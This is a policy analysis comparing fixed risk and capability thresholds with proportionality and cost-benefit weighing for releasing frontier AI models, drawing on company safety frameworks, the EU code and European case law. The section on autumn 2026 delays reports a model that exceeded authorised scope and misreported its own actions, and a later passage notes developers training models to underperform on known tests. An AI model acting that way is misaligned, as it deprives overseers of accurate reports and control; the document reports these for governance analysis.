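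## Would fixed risk limits decide better than case-by-case weighing?

In June 2026, when the public already had Claude Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government argued about how dangerous it was. Most large developers try to settle such questions earlier by naming certain dangerous abilities in advance and promising not to release a model that has them without adequate safeguards. Before a launch, the company then has to determine only whether the model has any of these abilities and whether the safeguards work. In theory, it does not have to weigh a possible epidemic against its customers' convenience.

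### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Under a capability threshold, a model needs extra safeguards if it can do a specified thing, such as guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm is allowed to be. For example, it could forbid a release that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

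Older industries often use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because these limit the harm itself. The danger from a capable model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access and how well society has prepared, so a developer who looks only at capabilities may restrict a model too much. But testers can measure capabilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate risks. The article therefore recommends that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push a model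 past that level, and base its everyday decisions on those capabilities.

The earlier example of the model with dangerous knowledge of viruses shows how this could work. Suppose a legislature will accept a yearly chance of one in 5,000 that the model leads to an attack killing a million people. If each attacker who gets serious help has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the limit allows 100,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20 such attackers a year. Without safeguards there would be 100, so the safeguards have to stop at least 80 per cent of them. Testers can measure whether a filter stops 80 per cent of realistic attempts, although they cannot measure the yearly chance of a successful attack.

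The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 calculations during training, has a more modest purpose than a fixed risk limit. Training computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

### Company policies and the EU code

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

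The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with a High capability significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model with a Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which a model reaches when it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards.

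OpenAI and DeepMind both measure biological danger against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI. This avoids a weakness of marginal risk, where each release raises the baseline for the next. With a 2021 baseline, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by arguing that a rival released a similar model last month.

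Neither company has a full equivalent of the necessity stage. They promise enough safeguards, but not to choose the ones that burden honest users least or to ask whether a more cautious form of release would bring the same benefits. The thresholds also largely leave out balancing, though applying the word "sufficiently" can involve it, since somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable. OpenAI's policy lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

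Under an earlier, stricter version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps capability thresholds but separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explains that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

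Two of the four thresholds in the new policy concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep using filters, having outsiders try to break them, and exempting trusted users. The other two thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. None of the four deals specifically with people who use a model for cyberattacks.

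Anthropic's policy comes closest to balancing. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report that explains whether, and why, a model's benefits justify its risks. If the report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must describe those rivals and the benefits of going ahead, and both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must approve it. In other cases, the chief executive and one senior officer decide. The policy also promises a pause in some situations, for instance when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise covers only models that can automate AI research, so a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses but without that ability would not trigger a pause.

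The EU's Code of Practice combines fixed tiers with a good deal of discretion. Measure 4.1, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires providers who sign the code to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached, and to leave a safety margin. Measure 4.2 allows them to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market.

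The code prescribes the form of risk limits without setting a number, because each provider chooses its own tiers and justifies what risk it considers acceptable. The AI Act requires the code's measures to be proportionate to the risks, so providers of less dangerous models have less to do. This requirement is narrower than the proportionality test. It adjusts a provider's effort to the danger, but neither it nor the code requires the provider to take into account what users would lose.

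### Two delays in autumn 2026

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

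OpenAI halted the rollout because of the model's own conduct, so this was not a decision about catastrophic misuse. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is also a worse product, so customers lose less when the company withholds it. Andrea Baronchelli, a researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, compared it to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A model that gives excellent help with virology is more like a perfectly working car that a criminal drives into a crowd. Withholding that model is much harder to justify because its usefulness and its danger come from the same ability.

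In the same collection of reactions, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had decided. If only the company can see the "bar", outsiders get little of the predictability that a fixed limit should provide.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Its main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Alignment concerns the model's own conduct, while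 security is partly about misuse, since a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but the other two reports describe a delay to training. The confusion may come from another passage in Amodei's essay, which Johnson quotes. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. That pause is the clearest decision made on grounds of misuse, and it followed the usual threshold method, in which a more capable model has to wait for better safeguards.

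Anthropic based the training delay on a forecast instead of that method, because nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Judges reviewing a similar delay by a state would want to know what "satisfied" meant. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already complained about earlier slowdowns. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions, and said that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

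### Limiting how capable a model may be

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026).

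OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. A lower figure means better prediction, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable in general.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, which is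 what perplexity measures.

For catastrophic misuse, perplexity also fails to distinguish dangerous from harmless knowledge. When Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model became less dangerous, but its ability to predict ordinary text probably barely changed. A strict limit on perplexity would treat both versions alike, so it would be a poor fit for the aim of preventing misuse. Like training computation, perplexity could still signal that a model needs closer examination.

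Amodei also wants legal limits. He considered restricting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but preferred to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. His preferred limit lets developers comply by adding safeguards, which in terms of the necessity stage is milder than stopping altogether.

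### What speaks for and against a fixed limit

A developer who knows a fixed risk limit in advance can plan for it, and a regulator can apply it before a release. That matters most for open-weight models, because a court that takes eight months to weigh the interests will usually decide too late.

Fixed limits also help keep decision-makers from talking themselves into a release. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide, once they have found a risk, that it is acceptable. Just before a launch, customers are waiting for the model, but nobody knows who the victims of a possible attack would be. People who agreed on the limit a year earlier, without knowing whose model would reach it first, had less reason to favour a particular answer.

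Anthropic's change of policy shows how weak this protection is when a company can rewrite its own limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more forgiving. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow in practice, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both concerns are reasons for a legislature to set the limit, since it has no product to launch and can bind all the competitors at once.

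Critics also call fixed limits arbitrary. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, asks why a company should define a catastrophe as 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and who has the authority to choose. She warns that a developer might argue for a higher number to escape stricter rules. Every numerical limit is arbitrary to some extent. A driver at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but people accept speed limits because arguing about each journey would be worse.

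Gaming the limits is a more serious problem. A developer can train a model to perform badly on a known test, or choose assumptions that bring its risk estimate just under the limit. It can also keep each model within the limit while the total risk from all its models grows. If ten models each carry a one in 5,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and each attracts its own attackers, the yearly chance that at least one leads to a catastrophe is about one in 500. Kasirzadeh raises the related problem of attackers who combine several models, each safe enough when tested alone.

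Detailed rules can make testing worse. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months, but the company later extended the interval to six because the deadline had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The company acknowledged on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that one set of evaluations had been three days late, and said the extra days had improved them.

Finally, a fixed limit doesn't depend on the benefits of the particular model. A model that could speed up vaccine research and one that mainly writes advertisements would face the same decision if both help attackers equally. Whoever sets the limit can allow for the average benefit of AI models, but not for the greater benefit of an unusually valuable model.

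### Plain cost-benefit analysis

At the other extreme, cost-benefit analysis requires an analyst to estimate all the gains and losses from each option, usually in money, multiply the uncertain ones by their probability and recommend the option with the highest total. This method counts benefits that a threshold leaves out and shows when a safeguard costs more than it is worth. It also lets a regulator compare money spent on filters with money spent on vaccines.

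In the case about antibiotics in animal feed, the Court of First Instance called cost-benefit analysis a particular expression of proportionality, but the two can give different answers. Suppose a filter would prevent harm worth 100 million euros a year and cost users 40 million, while restricting the model to vetted customers would prevent 120 million and cost 90 million. Cost-benefit analysis favours the filter, because its net gain is 60 million and that of vetted access is 30 million. Under the proportionality test, a regulator could still choose vetted access, because the filter protects less well and the harm vetted access prevents is greater than its cost. A judge who followed Aharon Barak would compare the extra protection with the extra burden. Vetted access costs 50 million more and prevents only 20 million more in harm, so that judge would reject it, though an EU court applying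 its lenient standard probably would not.

Cost-benefit analysis is often stricter about waste. Its main weakness is that it does not account for who gains and who loses. Suppose a model gives 400 million people one euro's worth of entertainment each a year and is expected to cause 30 deaths. If the analyst values each life at 10 million euros, the deaths count as 300 million euros against 400 million in benefits, and the release passes. The people who die may never have used the model. Rights exist partly to stop a government from letting enough small pleasures outweigh someone's life.

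It also depends completely on numbers that nobody has, such as an attacker's chance of success in the virus example. An analyst who has to add up the totals needs the exact figure, but a court that only has to decide whether a restriction is clearly excessive can sometimes manage without it.

A careless analyst can also make the risk look fixed by comparing only "release" with "do not release". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. A good analyst would include safer options, but the necessity stage requires every analyst to look for them before weighing begins.

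### Where European law refuses to weigh

European law exempts some rights from balancing. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception. In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), police had threatened a kidnapper with severe pain to make him reveal where he was holding an eleven-year-old boy. They hoped to save the boy, who was already dead. The European Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment and that the wish to save a life could not justify it.

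*Saadi v Italy* (2008) comes closer to a limit on risk. Italy wanted to deport a man suspected of terrorism to Tunisia, where he might face torture. The British government, which had joined the case, argued that the court should weigh the danger he posed to the public against the danger to him. The judges refused and asked only whether there were substantial grounds for believing that he faced a real risk of ill-treatment. Once they found such a risk, the danger he posed could not justify deporting him. Like deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, deciding whether a risk is "real" takes judgement, but it does not require comparing the risk with any benefits.

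The EU Charter sets a similar limit by requiring every restriction of a right to respect the essence of that right. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life. The court did not consider how many crimes such a law might prevent. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the stored data did not include what people had said, so the judges found the essence of the right intact and applied the proportionality test. A court can therefore apply a fixed limit first and weigh only if the law respects that limit.

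A state can always obey an absolute rule such as the ban on torture, but it cannot always avoid every risk of catastrophe, because withholding a model could leave a power grid undefended while releasing it helps attackers. Absolute rules also protect people from the state, whereas a limit on AI risk would mostly protect them from third parties. The closest German precedent for such a limit is the *Kalkar* standard for nuclear power, under which experts must be able to regard a catastrophe as practically excluded.

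Dutch law on dangerous industrial sites offers a more precise model. Rules adopted in 2004 barred planners from allowing new homes where the yearly chance that an accident would kill a permanent resident exceeded one in a million. For accidents that might kill many people at once, the authorities had a guideline instead, which they could exceed if they gave reasons. The probability it allowed fell a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in the possible number of deaths. With AI misuse, each person's risk is tiny and the disaster is the main concern, so a legislature would need to apply the firmer limit to the disaster.

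### A ceiling on risk, with proportionality below it

A combined procedure could start with a ceiling on residual risk, set by a legislature. If a model exceeds the ceiling even with its safeguards, the developer may not release it in that form, whatever its benefits. Below the ceiling, a regulator applies the ordinary proportionality test to any further restriction. This resembles the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which has a middle zone below the level of intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues report that critics call ALARP vague, and the four stages of the proportionality test would at least give the middle zone a clearer structure.

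A fixed risk limit should apply to a form of release, not to the model. This would resolve many cases where a release could help prevent one catastrophe but enable another, because the people who defend a power grid can have vetted access even if a public release would be too dangerous. The limit should also have an expiry date, since safeguards and attackers both improve. A regulator should count only the danger that a new release adds to what open-weight models already in circulation pose.

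The earlier example set the ceiling at a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, or 20 attackers who get serious help. Two invented models show how the procedure works.

The first is the virus model, offered as a paid service with a biology filter. Ten attackers a year still get serious help, which gives a chance of one in 10,000. This is half the ceiling, so the regulator goes on to the proportionality test. With the filter, the expected deaths are 100 a year. Under a ban, one attacker a year would still get help through theft, so the ban would prevent 90 of those deaths. Research with the filtered model would save 300 lives, so a ban is disproportionate. The regulator also considers a stricter filter that would let only five attackers through and prevent 50 expected deaths. If that filter blocked so many harmless questions that research saved 150 lives instead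 of 300, the regulator should reject it and allow the release with the original filter.

The second model is just as dangerous but much more useful to medicine, and its developer wants to publish the parameters. Users could then remove any filter on their own computers, so 100 attackers a year would get serious help. The chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, and the expected deaths come to 1,000 a year. The developer shows that open access would help hospitals and laboratories save 2,000 lives a year. Cost-benefit analysis would approve the release, with a net gain of 1,000 lives a year, but the combined procedure forbids it because the chance of catastrophe is five times the ceiling.

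That refusal looks less harsh once the regulator compares other forms of release. A filtered service would cause 100 expected deaths a year, so it would do better than open weights if it still saved more than 1,100 of the 2,000 lives. The developer could also remove the most dangerous virology from the training data. If this reduced the number of attackers who got serious help to 15, the chance would fall to about one in 6,700, which would put the open release under the ceiling. The regulator could then weigh it against the filtered service.

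Sometimes no safer form of release will keep enough of the benefit. By the best available estimate, the risk ceiling then leads to more deaths than allowing the release would. The reason to accept this is that the estimate may be badly wrong, and wrongly allowing a release does more harm than wrongly refusing one. If an attacker's real chance of success is one in a million, refusing the release results in a net 1,900 extra deaths a year until better evidence persuades the regulator to allow it. If the chance is one in 10,000, publishing the model results in a net 8,000 extra deaths a year, and nobody can withdraw it.

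The procedure still requires weighing, because the legislature has to choose the one-in-5,000 limit. A provider could challenge that limit in court as a disproportionate restriction on its freedom, for example by showing that the law tolerates much greater dangers from chemical plants. The judges would review the limit once, for all developers, with time to hear experts, instead of hearing the same argument from each company just before a launch.
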